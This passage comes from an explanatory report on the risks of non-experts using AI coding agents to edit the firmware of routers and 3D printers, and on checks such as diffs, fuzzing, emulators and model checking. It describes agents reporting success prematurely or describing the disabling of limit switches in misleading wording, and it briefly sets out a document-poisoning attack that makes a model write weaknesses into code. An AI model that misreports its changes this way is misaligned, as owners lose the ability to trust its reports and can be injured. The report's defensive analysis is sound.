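Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, and that fixing each software flaw as it was found did not make the Therac-25 safe. They also say that a couple of programming courses do not qualify anyone to write safety-critical software. A hobby router can do far less harm than a radiation machine, but the comparison between the two Theracs applies directly to it, because an emergency-stop button wired to the controller's input works only as long as the firmware does. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective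 after 30 years, Leveson found that software often controls even the hardware backups that remain.

### How often software is to blame

Accidents attributed to software are rare in the records, which is partly why Therac-25 is famous. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes 28 accidents with automated machines in which investigators looked for technical causes. They blamed a programming error in two and electrical interference in one. Jammed, worn or defective parts were the most frequent cause. These figures may understate the role of software, because they date from before 1998, when fewer machines ran on it, and because investigators find a broken bracket more easily than a timing error in code.

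When control systems do fail, the code itself is often sound. *Out of control*, a study from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, analysed 34 incidents. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, these were the primary causes:

| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
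| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The sample is small, and the analysis dates from 1995, though HSE's *Out of control* (2003) says that the findings still apply. Leveson and Turner agree that most computer-related accidents come from omissions in the requirements. Flawless code from a language model would therefore still leave a large source of accidents, because the owner's request is the specification. In the dust extractor example, the code works as designed, but the request did not cover what should happen when suction returns.

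Medical device recalls are stronger evidence that changes to software introduce faults. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributed 242 of 3,140 recalls from 1992 to 1998, or 7.7%, to software. In 192 of those 242, or 79%, a change made after the product's release had introduced the defect. The FDA did not count the changes that went well, so the 79% is not the risk that an average change introduces a defect. However, device manufacturers employ programmers and have a legal duty to control their designs, while a hobbyist with a coding agent usually has neither.

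General injury statistics indicate how severe machine injuries can be, but not how often edited firmware causes them. MSC Direct, a tool supplier that quotes US labour statistics, reports that 3,580 workplace amputations in 2018 involved machinery, 58% of the total. This figure covers employees and all types of machine, from meat slicers to presses, but excludes home workshops. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that at two Swedish vehicle plants, 80% of injuries from machine movements were to hands and fingers, compared with 40% in other accidents.

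### Injuries from AI-written firmware

None of the owners whose AI-assisted edits appear in the earlier sections reported an injury or a fire. Maslow owners discuss broken parts worth $5 in detail on their forum, so they would probably have mentioned a serious injury. This is modest evidence that severe injuries are not frequent among people who post there, but it is little evidence about anyone else.

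Such accounts also do not come from a random sample. Even if they did, twenty machines without an injury would be compatible with an injury rate as high as 14%. Nobody knows how many people run AI-edited firmware either, so a count of accidents cannot be converted into an accident rate.

Official reports seldom give enough detail to show whether a firmware edit caused an accident. Fabbaloo's *Austrian House Fire Sparks Debate* covers a fire in a home study where a 3D printer had been running since the morning. The police attributed the fire to a "technical defect", which could mean a cable, a power supply or the firmware. To trace an accident to an edit, an investigator would need the program from the chip, the previous version and some record of what the machine was doing. A fire may destroy all three, and someone whose hand was cut by a machine has little reason to look for them.

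Investigators missed software faults even at hospitals with physicists on the staff. In December 1985 a woman treated in Yakima developed striped burns on her hip. AECL denied that its machine could have caused the burns, and the hospital staff considered whether her heating pad had caused them before recording the cause as unknown. The staff had trusted the machine partly because AECL had claimed that its latest modifications improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". They identified the overdose only about a year later, after the second accident there. Six overdoses at four hospitals, all on the same model of machine, eventually formed a pattern. If custom firmware runs on only one router, there may never be a second case to compare with the first.

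### Who is exposed

The danger of a given fault depends heavily on where the machine stands and who is nearby.

| Setting | Most likely serious harm | What usually limits it | What adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised hobby router | Hand injury to the owner | The owner can see the fault and cut the power | Repeated test runs at close range |
| Unattended printer or laser | Fire that spreads to the building | Heater checks, a metal enclosure, a smoke alarm | Hours without anyone watching |
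| Shared workshop | Injury to someone who did not make the edit | Staff, rules and inductions | Users who expect the old behaviour |
| Small factory | Crushing or amputation | Guards, interlocks and trained operators | Larger forces, and pressure to keep production going |

A router owner who follows Bar's advice and keeps one hand on the emergency stop can end most faults within a second or two. A router fault can also only hurt someone who is near the machine, but a printer's heater can start a fire while everyone is asleep, and the fire can reach people in other rooms. In *Safety Concerns Associated with 3D Printing and 3D Printed Consumer Products*, CPSC staff members Adair, Ayers and colleagues (2020) expect home printers to get little supervision because the jobs take so long. They also list the lack of fire detection and suppression near the printer as a hazard.

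In a shared workshop, the person at risk may not know that someone has changed the code. A member who has learned that the spindle stays off until someone presses start will reach for the cutter, and may be injured if a colleague's new macro starts the spindle without that press.

A factory has more protection but also stronger machines and more hours of exposure. That protection works only if people leave it in place. In 12 of 75 automation accidents in a study that the ILO Encyclopaedia cites, someone had disabled or bypassed a safety device, often to avoid holding up production. A coding agent makes a new kind of bypass easy, because an operator tired of a door sensor repeatedly stopping the line can ask for firmware that ignores it.

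## Why do users who cannot read the code miss its faults?

In *Alarm 1 hard limit*, an undated forum thread, a new router owner describes spending a day on about ten attempts to cut letters out of a sheet of MDF. Each time, the machine cut for up to ten minutes, then stopped and reported that it had hit a limit switch. Other members suspected electrical noise and recommended capacitors on the switch wires, or shielded cable kept away from the motor wires. As a quicker test, one also suggested turning off Grbl's hard limits with the command `$21=0`.

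Suppose the owner had asked a coding agent to "stop the false limit alarms". Reducing electrical noise in the wiring would satisfy that request, and so would switching off the limit protection. The owner could miss the difference for four reasons. The owner didn't specify that the machine must still stop when a limit switch is actually pressed. The owner cannot tell from the code which fix was used. Both fixes look the same during a normal cut. Finally, the agent will explain its change, and the owner could easily mistake a fluent explanation for evidence.

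### What the request leaves out

The full requirement is that the false alarms stop and the motors still halt whenever the carriage presses a switch. Most owners would agree with the second part as soon as someone mentioned it. They leave it out because the machine has always stopped at the switches, and people who ask for a change tend to describe what annoys them.

Other requirements are harder to supply, because owners can list the dangers they know from using the machine but not the ones that arise inside the program. Anyone who has used a router can write "the carriage must never hit the frame". It takes knowledge of the firmware to add that new code must not delay the step interrupt, or that a limit alarm must not be lost if it arrives while the main program is changing another flag.

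In *Don't Do It*, an opinion piece published in Electronic Design in August 2025, the editor William Wong argues that prompts are too imprecise to specify an embedded system, and that big holes are likely in rare cases critical to safety. He notes that lawyers give words exact meanings to avoid such imprecision. Models have improved since then, but better code does not supply a missing requirement, and inadequate specification was the largest cause of the control-system incidents that HSE analysed.

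### Judging an edit without reading it

The best-known early experiment on this question tested programmers. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave security-related tasks to 47 people, most of them students at US universities. All had shown that they could read a simple loop. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and 14 to work without one.

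The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. When asked to add a name to a database, 36% of them wrote code that let an attacker insert commands, compared with 7% of the other group. Yet on every task they rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. The sample was small, and when Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

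One participant had to write a C function that prints a number with commas. The assistant's answer passed the participant's own tests, even though the memory for the text was too small and large numbers could overflow. Grbl's developers once made a similar mistake in the function that prints numbers. A non-expert who tried the function on a few ordinary values would have accepted it too.

Codex is long out of date, so these error rates cannot be used to judge current models. The mismatch between confidence and security concerns people's behavior, and later studies have looked for it in users who do not program.

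For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional programming or data science experience. Each read eight of a language model's analyses of sales data. They saw a plain-language account of the method and results, but not the code. A note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

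Participants did not find any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They noticed wrong statements more often than missing steps. In one task, the model had to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Only five of the ten noticed this, although doing so takes no technical training.

Virk and Liu had checked every explanation against the code and corrected it where necessary, but a router owner gets no such help. An agent that has set `$21=0` might report that it "adjusted the limit settings to prevent false triggers". That sentence is true, but it doesn't mention that the machine no longer stops at its limit switches, and Virk and Liu's participants tended to overlook omissions.

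Researchers were slower to study non-programmers who build software with AI. *Vibe coding* (2025) acknowledges that none of the videos it analysed showed a non-programmer. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) then surveyed 162 people who code this way, including 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals.

The groups had similar opinions of the code. All tended to agree that it can look right and behave wrongly. They differed more in what they did about it:

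- About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. Only among non-developers did anyone report never checking it.
- Non-developers were more likely than professionals to prompt the model again instead of debugging the code themselves.
- Non-developers also agreed more that they give up on debugging because they cannot understand the code. On a five-point scale their median answer was 4, against 3 for novices and 2 for professionals.

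Participants reported their own habits, and the groups differed modestly. Group membership accounted for about 5% to 7% of the variation in the answers about prompting again and giving up. In all three groups, the median participant agreed that they judge code by running it to see what happens.

Prompting again is particularly risky in the limit-switch case. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the prompt. An owner who replies "it still stops" after each attempt will keep going until the alarms end. A real repair can fail to end them. One member in *Alarm 1 hard limit* had fitted a different type of switch and still had noise. Turning off the hard limits ends the alarms on the first try, so the longer the owner persists, the more likely the process is to end that way.

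### When the explanation becomes the evidence

An owner who cannot read the edit can still ask the agent whether the machine will stop at its switches. The answer may be correct, but it comes from the same agent that made the edit. If the edit was based on a mistake about how the switches work, the answer will probably repeat that mistake.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affected 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. Participants relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. For a router owner, the closest equivalent to a source is a setting they can look up in Grbl's manual. They can check there that `$21` controls hard limits without knowing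 C.

Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they do not know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), researchers offered participants AI advice that was usually wrong and let them answer "I don't know". With no money at stake, participants with the advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. Their confidence was about two and a half times as high. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this, so they could doubt the advice when they had a reason to. The risk of a crushed hand should be a stronger reason than a small payment, but only if the owner connects that risk with the changed setting.

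Both experiments used questions with short factual answers. Unlike the participants, someone who asks about a machine can test the answer on it, but most of the tests an owner would think of are normal cuts.

### What a hundred clean cuts can show

Suppose an edit contains a fault that ruins a certain share *p* of cuts, at random. The chance of *n* clean cuts in a row is then:

chance of no failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

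If the fault strikes 3% of cuts, the chance of 100 clean ones is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. The chance is 5% when the failure rate is 2.95%, so 100 faultless cuts are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3% per cut. For more than about 30 trials, this upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, n, an approximation called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for drug trials in which nobody was harmed.

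| Clean cuts in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a fault that occurs in one cut in a hundred would have a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 cuts. Someone who makes 250 cuts a year would encounter it two or three times a year on average.

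After each edit, a cautious owner treats the program as new and counts only the failure-free running since then. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that earlier success is no evidence that the latest fix worked. If an owner makes 60 clean cuts, has the agent reword a status message, and makes 40 more, only the last 40 count, and the limit is about 7%. The first 60 are excluded because an owner who cannot read the edit cannot confirm that it changed only the wording.

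Running a program longer also finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. A hobbyist can ignore one such fault, but not necessarily hundreds of them together. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistically proving the reliability of software on which lives depend would take an impractical amount of testing.

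A more serious limitation for the router owner is that the calculation covers only the conditions of the trial. If the carriage never reached a switch during the 100 cuts, the trial never tested the limit alarm, and the alarm's failure rate could be as high as 100%.

The false-alarm request shows how little normal cuts can reveal. The third repair in this table is the 50-millisecond filter from the earlier section's made-up example of a router moving at 100 mm/s.

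| Repair | Normal cut | Carriage presses a limit switch |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitor or shielded cable that cures the noise | No false alarm | The motors halt almost at once |
| `$21=0` | No false alarm | The carriage drives on into the frame |
| Software filter and feed hold | No false alarm from short pulses | The carriage stops 15 mm later |

A hundred clean cuts are about equally likely with any of these repairs, so they don't help the owner tell which one the agent made. The owner needs a test in which the machine would behave differently depending on the repair.

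Homing presses the limit switches, but even homing before every cut doesn't test the limit alarm, because Grbl disables the alarm and reads the switches differently while homing. The machine also homes as usual after `$21=0` turns off the hard limits, because a separate setting controls homing. The member who suggested the command thought it would prevent homing, so an owner who believed this could take a successful homing run as proof that the hard limits were still on.

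Normal cuts also don't test for a broken switch wire. With the switches in Grbl's standard setup, the chip reads a broken wire as an unpressed switch. If the wire breaks during a job, nothing changes on the screen or in the cut, and the owner finds out only at the next homing cycle or if the carriage reaches the end of the axis. The guide for drug trials recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before accepting that there was none, and a router owner who has watched only the workpiece has not checked the alarm.

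### What owners know and experts miss

Owners know things that programmers and models often don't, as Ian Abbott did about the edge of his table. In *GRBL limit switch alarm problem*, a member advises another owner to turn off the limits and homing temporarily, then restore the limits one at a time while watching the machine. If the alarms come only when the trimmer (the motor that turns the cutter) is running, the trimmer is probably the source of the noise. Someone standing at the machine can find this out in minutes without reading any code. Turning off hard limits can therefore be a sensible step in a diagnosis, but leaving them off is dangerous.

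A model can help with this kind of work. In the work-in-progress paper *WIP*, Ash and Hu (2026) describe engineering students who used a language model to find faults in physical circuits. Sessions went well when the student patiently eliminated the possible causes the model proposed and firmly corrected its misunderstandings. An owner who knows the machine could reject a theory that depends on a switch the machine does not have, but would find it much harder to correct a mistake about interrupts.

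Layout can help too. In a second survey, Virk and Liu showed 18 people the model's method as separate steps. Eight of the nine who saw only the steps noticed that the model had tried only one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives to each step. The groups were small, but a short list of what changed may be easier to judge than a long discussion of options.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a user who had taken an online course in Google's AI tools wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had the model build it, then tested it and got the bugs corrected. The paper concludes that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, even though the tool still makes significant mistakes. This is a single case, and a mistake in a trip planner is much easier to reverse than a machine crashing into a clamp.

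People who can read code can miss its faults too. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who work with AI coding tools, most of them software engineers. All but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, including about one in ten of those with up to seven years of experience and about half of those with more. Those who read more carefully tended to report fewer such bugs (a correlation of −0.53), though this does not prove that reading prevented them.

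Professionals therefore often skip reading the code, which non-experts cannot do at all. But a professional who becomes suspicious can go back and read it, while a non-expert has to find another kind of test or ask someone else.

Almost all these studies concern websites, databases or factual questions. Apart from Ash and Hu's, the study closest to machines is *Inline Visualization and Manipulation of Real-Time Hardware Log* (2026), in which researchers interviewed eight makers and two instructors who build devices with boards such as the Arduino. The interviewees had trouble finding their way through long text logs, following the order in which the code ran, and interpreting the readings. At least three of the makers had six or more years of software experience, so a non-expert would probably find these tasks harder.

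None of the studies observed non-experts changing the firmware of a machine that cuts or heats. Their error rates don't carry over to this case, but the habit of judging code by running it probably does, because the owners' accounts in the earlier sections show the same habit. Some faults, such as a carriage that moves the wrong way, are easier to notice on a machine than faults on a website. Faults in protections are harder to notice, because testing a protection means creating the situation it is meant to prevent.

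### Whether better models help

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent completed the task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

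With the agent, students who knew less about web programming produced code as accurate as the stronger students' code but understood it less, so accurate code was no longer a sign that a student could explain it. Students who copied prompts or accepted edits automatically also tended to understand their code less. All the participants had studied programming. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, so the experiment does not show what happens as models improve.

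Two larger datasets give different results. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) classified 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something such as code or a document, users gave more detailed instructions but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. Anthropic suggests this may be because polished output looks finished. It also notes that users may have tested the code elsewhere, which the conversations would not show.

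Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, examined 335 public projects that their owners described as vibe-coded. The share with automated tests rose from 42.9% in 2025 to 57.4% in 2026, and reached 72.2% late in the year, still below the roughly 90% of popular projects that have tests. Readers cannot tell from these figures whether a person or a model chose the tests, or whether the tests cover the dangerous cases. Agents also sometimes overlook faults that appear in their own test output.

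A survey by Fawzy and colleagues found that people who spent more time coding without AI checked AI-written code more often. If better models lead people to write less code themselves, checking could become rarer. But the survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot show such a trend.

Less checking would not necessarily mean more accidents, because newer models may make fewer faults. Suppose an older model puts a serious fault into 10% of its edits and the owner catches half of them, so 5% of edits go into use with a fault. If a newer model puts a serious fault into only 2% of its edits, the rate falls to 2% even if the owner stops checking. But if editing becomes so easy that the owner makes five times as many edits, the machine receives twice as many faults as before. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for machine firmware.

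## Which checks can find a fault before the machine moves?

An owner who cannot read an edit can still test it with the motors unplugged, when a fault wastes only time. In *Letting an LLM write embedded code*, the training company Ac6 advises programmers to treat a model's code like the work of a capable intern with no hardware experience. It recommends compiling the code with all warnings on, running static analysis (automatic inspection of the source code for errors), reviewing a few dangerous points by hand, and testing on the real chip. Ac6 says only the review requires an engineer. The other steps run automatically, but somebody still has to interpret the output and decide whether a test covered the dangerous case.

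### Comparing the edit with the original

The cheapest check is a diff, a listing of the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Suppose an owner asks for a clearer limit alarm message and gets this edit, where a minus marks an old line and a plus marks its replacement:

```diff
# Constructed example (d): "make the limit alarm message clearer"
  report.c
-   print("ALARM:1");
+   print("ALARM:1 - limit switch pressed");
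  defaults.h
-   #define DEFAULT_HARD_LIMIT_ENABLE 1
+   #define DEFAULT_HARD_LIMIT_ENABLE 0
```

An owner who doesn't know C can still see that an edit to some wording also changed a second file, or that a line about hard limits went from 1 to 0. The owner can then reject the edit or ask why that file or line changed.

Checking a diff works only while edits are small. In *Using Claude Code for embedded work*, a forum thread active in June 2026, an engineer says he would not sign off on 3,000 lines of model-written code as a black box. An owner can keep diffs short by asking for one change at a time and saving a copy of the program before each one.

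The machine's settings need the same comparison. On Grbl, the command `$$` prints all of them. An owner who saves that list before and after flashing can see whether `$21` has changed from 1 to 0, even if the agent described the change as an adjustment.

A diff shows the changed lines but not how the rest of the program depends on them. For example, a calculation added to Grbl's segment function would look harmless, but the homing routine relies on that function being fast.

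It also doesn't show which program is on the chip. In *Giving Claude Code a Logic Analyser*, Molloy (2026) lists four conditions for a change to have worked: the agent edited the right file, the build used that file and the intended configuration, the chip is running that build, and the board does what the change was meant to do. Molloy, a professor at Dublin City University, warns that an agent will report success after the first. An owner can check that the chip is running the right build by having the agent put a new label in the version text of every build, then reading the label back from the chip. During the Maslow grid tests, this would have shown whether one failed run had used the wrong file.

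### Compiler warnings

A compiler can warn about code that is legal but suspicious. With GCC, the compiler that builds Grbl, the options `-Wall` and `-Wextra` turn on a broad set of warnings, and `-Werror` makes the build fail on any warning. Ac6 considers invented registers the most common failure in AI-written embedded code, and says these options catch a good share of them. The options miss a register name that exists on a related chip and comes from a shared header file. The program then writes to the wrong place, and the fault may appear weeks later on one board in ten.

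The standard options also miss the fault in the router example, where 40,000 steps do not fit into a 16-bit number. GCC reports that line only with a further option, `-Wconversion`, which warns when a value may change when it is stored in a smaller variable. A model can silence the warning by writing `(int16_t)` in front of the calculation, which marks the conversion as deliberate, but the carriage still goes to −319.2 mm.

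An owner who is not an expert can ask an agent to build the original and the edited program with the same options and list only the new warnings. Older projects often produce many harmless warnings, so the total means little. For each new warning, the owner should ask what could happen on the machine instead of just telling the agent to remove it.

### Static analysis and the MISRA C rules

Static analysis tools such as the free program Cppcheck trace how values could move through the code. They can find an array that is too short or a variable without a starting value, the kinds of fault that affected the Maslow's calibration grid. But they have no information about the wiring or the size of the table, so they can't detect a reversed limit switch.

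Many of these tools also check code against the MISRA C rules, which the car industry developed to keep programmers away from error-prone parts of the language. Programmers must always follow mandatory rules, can depart from required rules if they justify it in writing, and can treat advisory rules as recommendations.

In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a technical report from Middle East Technical University (METU) in Ankara, Öztop (2026) tested how well AI-written code follows these rules. Öztop asked six AI tools to write two small C programs that complied fully with MISRA C. Each tool wrote each program three times, which gave 36 files. A commercial analyser, PC-lint Plus, then counted the violations.

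On the easier program, a checksum, the tools averaged 0.3 to 2.3 violations. The harder one was an encoder that removes zero bytes from a message so that a zero can mark its end. It requires careful handling of memory, and the results were worse:

| Tool | Average violations per encoder program | Programs that passed the functional test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a compile error |
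| ChatGPT | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

Claude's programs broke the fewest MISRA rules but failed most often, as two of the three inserted extra zeros. Three runs per tool are too few to rank the tools, and the report is inconsistent about which versions it used. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote an unrequested decoder, so their programs had more code that could break rules. Still, one program with few violations and a wrong output shows that a clean MISRA report does not mean the code works.

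The number of violations is also a poor measure of danger. In the encoder programs, 68 of the 132 violations were of an advisory rule that a function should have only one exit. Only three concerned pointers that could reach an invalid memory address, which Öztop marked as a critical safety issue. A non-expert can run the analyser but may not recognise the three critical violations. Öztop calls this the "False Confidence Trap", in which novices get code that works but lack the judgment to see why it might fail.

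### Unit tests on a PC

A unit test calls one function with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. For the router with 80 steps per millimetre, a test might check that the function converts a 500 mm move to 40,000 steps. The test runs in a fraction of a second and needs no hardware.

Before firmware can be tested on an ordinary computer, the code must separate calculations from commands to the chip. Altium's *Behind the Scenes with AI Embedded Development*, a guide from a maker of circuit design software, recommends this arrangement because a language model can then write and test most of the program without the chip. Older firmware often mixes the two, and rearranging it extensively just to make it testable could introduce new faults.

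A test run on a PC can also give the wrong result. A plain `int` has 32 bits on most PCs, so the 500 mm test would pass there even if the step count overflows on the Arduino Uno. PC tests also miss faults that depend on interrupts or pins.

Non-experts can contribute a lot here because they know how the machine should physically behave. They can give the longest travel, the highest speed and the position of each switch, and ask for a test at each extreme.

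### An emulator with changing inputs

An emulator runs the compiled firmware file, so numbers have the same sizes as on the chip. It helps most when the test changes the inputs while the program runs, because many broken programs pass checks based on compiling or on printed messages, as Zhao and colleagues found.

An agent could test the 50-millisecond limit switch filter from the earlier example in an emulator. It would start a move at 100 mm/s, press the simulated switch and count the step pulses that follow. With the filter and feed hold, the carriage needs another 15 mm to stop, which is 1,200 pulses at 80 pulses per mm. With Grbl's normal limit alarm, almost no pulses would follow. The test has to use the machine's top speed, because at 10 mm/s the filtered version would send only 48 extra pulses.

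The simulated wiring must match the real machine. The owner can help by writing a table of pins, parts and the state of each pin when its switch is pressed.

Timing is harder to reproduce. A general-purpose emulator may execute instructions correctly but not in the same time as the chip, and it may send a serial message instantly. It would then miss the delay caused by the message that blocks the step routine for 1.74 milliseconds.

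### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of random or malformed input and watching for a crash or a missed deadline. For a router, the input could be half a line of G-code, a coordinate with 40 digits or a message cut off in the middle. A non-expert can understand the basic result because a controller should never freeze, whatever it receives. But a wrong movement is not a crash, so a fuzzer could send the 500 mm command thousands of times without reporting a fault unless someone also specified the expected position.

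Abtahi and Azim (2025), in *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, combined fuzzing with automatic repair. GPT-4 wrote firmware for FreeRTOS, a small operating system that lets a microcontroller switch between several tasks. The firmware read sensors and handled network messages. It then went through a repeated cycle:

1. The firmware ran in QEMU, a widely used emulator, while a script sent it random input.
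2. Cppcheck and another static analyser searched the source for unsafe memory operations.
3. The firmware logged missed deadlines, and a script searched the log for those and for words such as "overflow".
4. GPT-4 received the errors, sorted by type, and wrote patches.
5. The patched firmware went through the same tests again.

Three specialised AI agents advised on security threats, speed and compliance with standards. With all three, the system fixed 92.4% of the vulnerabilities it identified, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4 without the agents. The threat agent alone raised the figure to 86.5%. The longest measured run of a critical task fell from 12.8 to 8.6 milliseconds.

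The 92.4% is the share of detected flaws that the system fixed, so the finished firmware may still contain flaws that the tests missed. If the tests find 10 of a program's 20 flaws and the system fixes 9 of those 10, the rate is 90% and 11 flaws remain. Abtahi and Azim do not report how many flaws they found. They describe fuzzers that look for untested parts of a program, but the version of the system they evaluated used random input and searched the logs.

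They also acknowledge that emulation cannot fully reproduce a real device's timing, attached parts and limited resources. The 8.6 milliseconds is the longest time they observed, so a longer one could occur. They planned tests on physical boards, including the ESP32. People still had to help with incomplete fixes and hardware-specific limits.

Ordinary fuzzing, which looks for a crash or a visible output, can also miss what happens inside a device. *Enhancing Power Fuzzing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, covers a method that measures a chip's power consumption instead. A chip draws slightly different amounts of current for different instructions, so an unusual power trace can show that an input has triggered a hidden part of the program.

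Another Waterloo thesis, *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems*, applies this method to firmware that has changed unexpectedly. It is meant for companies that build purchased components into their products and cannot see the source code. A fuzzer sends inputs, and the power trace shows whether the component has responded in a new way. The method consistently detected responses involving at least five instructions that use memory. A reversed comparison might alter just one instruction, so the method could miss a small but dangerous edit unless the edit sent the program down a different path. Most owners could not use the method, because it requires special equipment and careful filtering of electrical noise.

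The same thesis proposes canary functions, which test the model's reference material. Some coding tools search a collection of documents for examples before they write code, and an attacker who plants a document there can cause the model to write a weakness into the program. To detect this, the developer chooses a few functions that already have tests. Whenever someone adds documents to the collection, the developer has the model write those functions again and reruns the tests. A new failure suggests that the added documents are harmful, but a single failure could be chance because a model's output varies. Tool makers could do this more easily than a router owner whose agent reads forum posts.

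### Measuring the real chip's pins

A hardware-in-the-loop test of router firmware can start with a spare controller board and no motors. A logic analyser, an instrument that records when each pin goes high or low, can then measure three of the constructed faults:

| Test on the bare board | Correct firmware | Faulty firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Command a 500 mm move | 40,000 step pulses | 25,536 pulses in the opposite direction |
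| Finish a segment at 100 mm/s and go on to the next | A pulse every 125 microseconds | A gap of about 1.74 milliseconds |
| Press a limit switch at 100 mm/s | Pulses stop almost at once | About 1,200 more pulses |

Molloy built a small version of such a setup for Claude Code, which could write, build and flash firmware but could not detect whether an LED had come on. He used a development board that accepts new firmware without a button press, so the agent could repeat the cycle by itself. A measuring instrument recorded the signals on the board's pins, and a script turned the recordings into numbers.

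He also restricted what the agent could do. One file described the wiring and the rules, and another contained the correct values, written down before anyone took a measurement. A third listed which commands the agent could run freely, which it had to ask about and which it could never run. An automatic rule stopped the agent if it tried to finish while a build was still unmeasured.

In one evening, the measurements revealed two builds in which the agent's changes did not have the intended effect, and a 10-microsecond delay in the response to a button. Molloy says nobody would find that delay by reading the source. One voltage reading looked realistic but was clipped because the true value lay outside the measurement range. This is one engineer's account of a simple board with lights and buttons, so it does not show how often the method would find faults in a motion controller.

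Engineers who use agents this way still make many of the judgments themselves. O'Flynn (2026), in *The Tireless Intern*, describes using Codex and Claude Code for firmware, web interfaces and hardware tests. His title compares the agent to an intern, as Ac6 does. The drone maker Bitcraze let an agent work directly with one of its small drones. In *Embedded development with AI agents*, the company judged the agent capable enough to get a new sensor board working but still wanted a human in the loop.

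The agent can build and flash the firmware repeatedly, but someone with experience has to choose which pins to measure, connect the instrument safely, set the expected values and notice when a reading is implausible. Ac6 also recommends that an engineer check that each register matches the chip's manual, that variables shared with an interrupt are marked `volatile`, and that every waiting loop has a time limit. The `volatile` check would not catch the position that changes halfway through a read, so the engineer must also look for reads and writes that an interrupt can split.

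Molloy published his files, and an owner could copy the arrangement. The expected values would have to come from the owner's machine.

### Review by a second model

Asking another model to review an edit takes a few minutes, but judging its answer can take much longer. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems on VibeOS, an operating system with about 15,000 lines of C, written with substantial help from a language model. One, FM-Agent, relies mainly on language models to find faults. It reported 120 possible faults, and the researchers confirmed 20.

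When 100 of 120 fault reports are false, a programmer can discard them, but a non-expert may ask for fixes to all 120 and end up with many unnecessary changes to the firmware. It is better to ask for a specific test, such as "press the X limit switch while the machine is homing", and the result that would prove the fault. The owner can then have the test run in an emulator or on a bare board.

The other system, the researchers' own BMC-Agent, uses a mathematical checker described below. It reported 43 possible faults, of which the researchers confirmed 21. However, FM-Agent found six faults that involved broken agreements between parts of the program or steps in the wrong order, and BMC-Agent found none of that kind. In one of the six, an audio function reported success after part of the transfer had failed. A machine that carries on after a failed safety step has a similar fault, so a second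 model's review can find faults that a more rigorous tool misses.

### Proving a stated property

Bounded model checking covers every input up to a fixed number of steps, whereas tests cover only selected inputs. A tool turns the program and a required property into a logical formula, then searches for any input that breaks the property.

For the router, the property could be "the stored step count equals the distance times 80, for any distance from 0 to 800 mm". The checker would return a counterexample just above 409.59 mm, where the count reaches 32,768 and no longer fits. If it found no counterexample, the property would hold within the limits of the check. For example, a checker that follows a loop for only 64 passes from a counter value of zero would miss the counter returning to zero on pass 256, as it did on the Therac-25.

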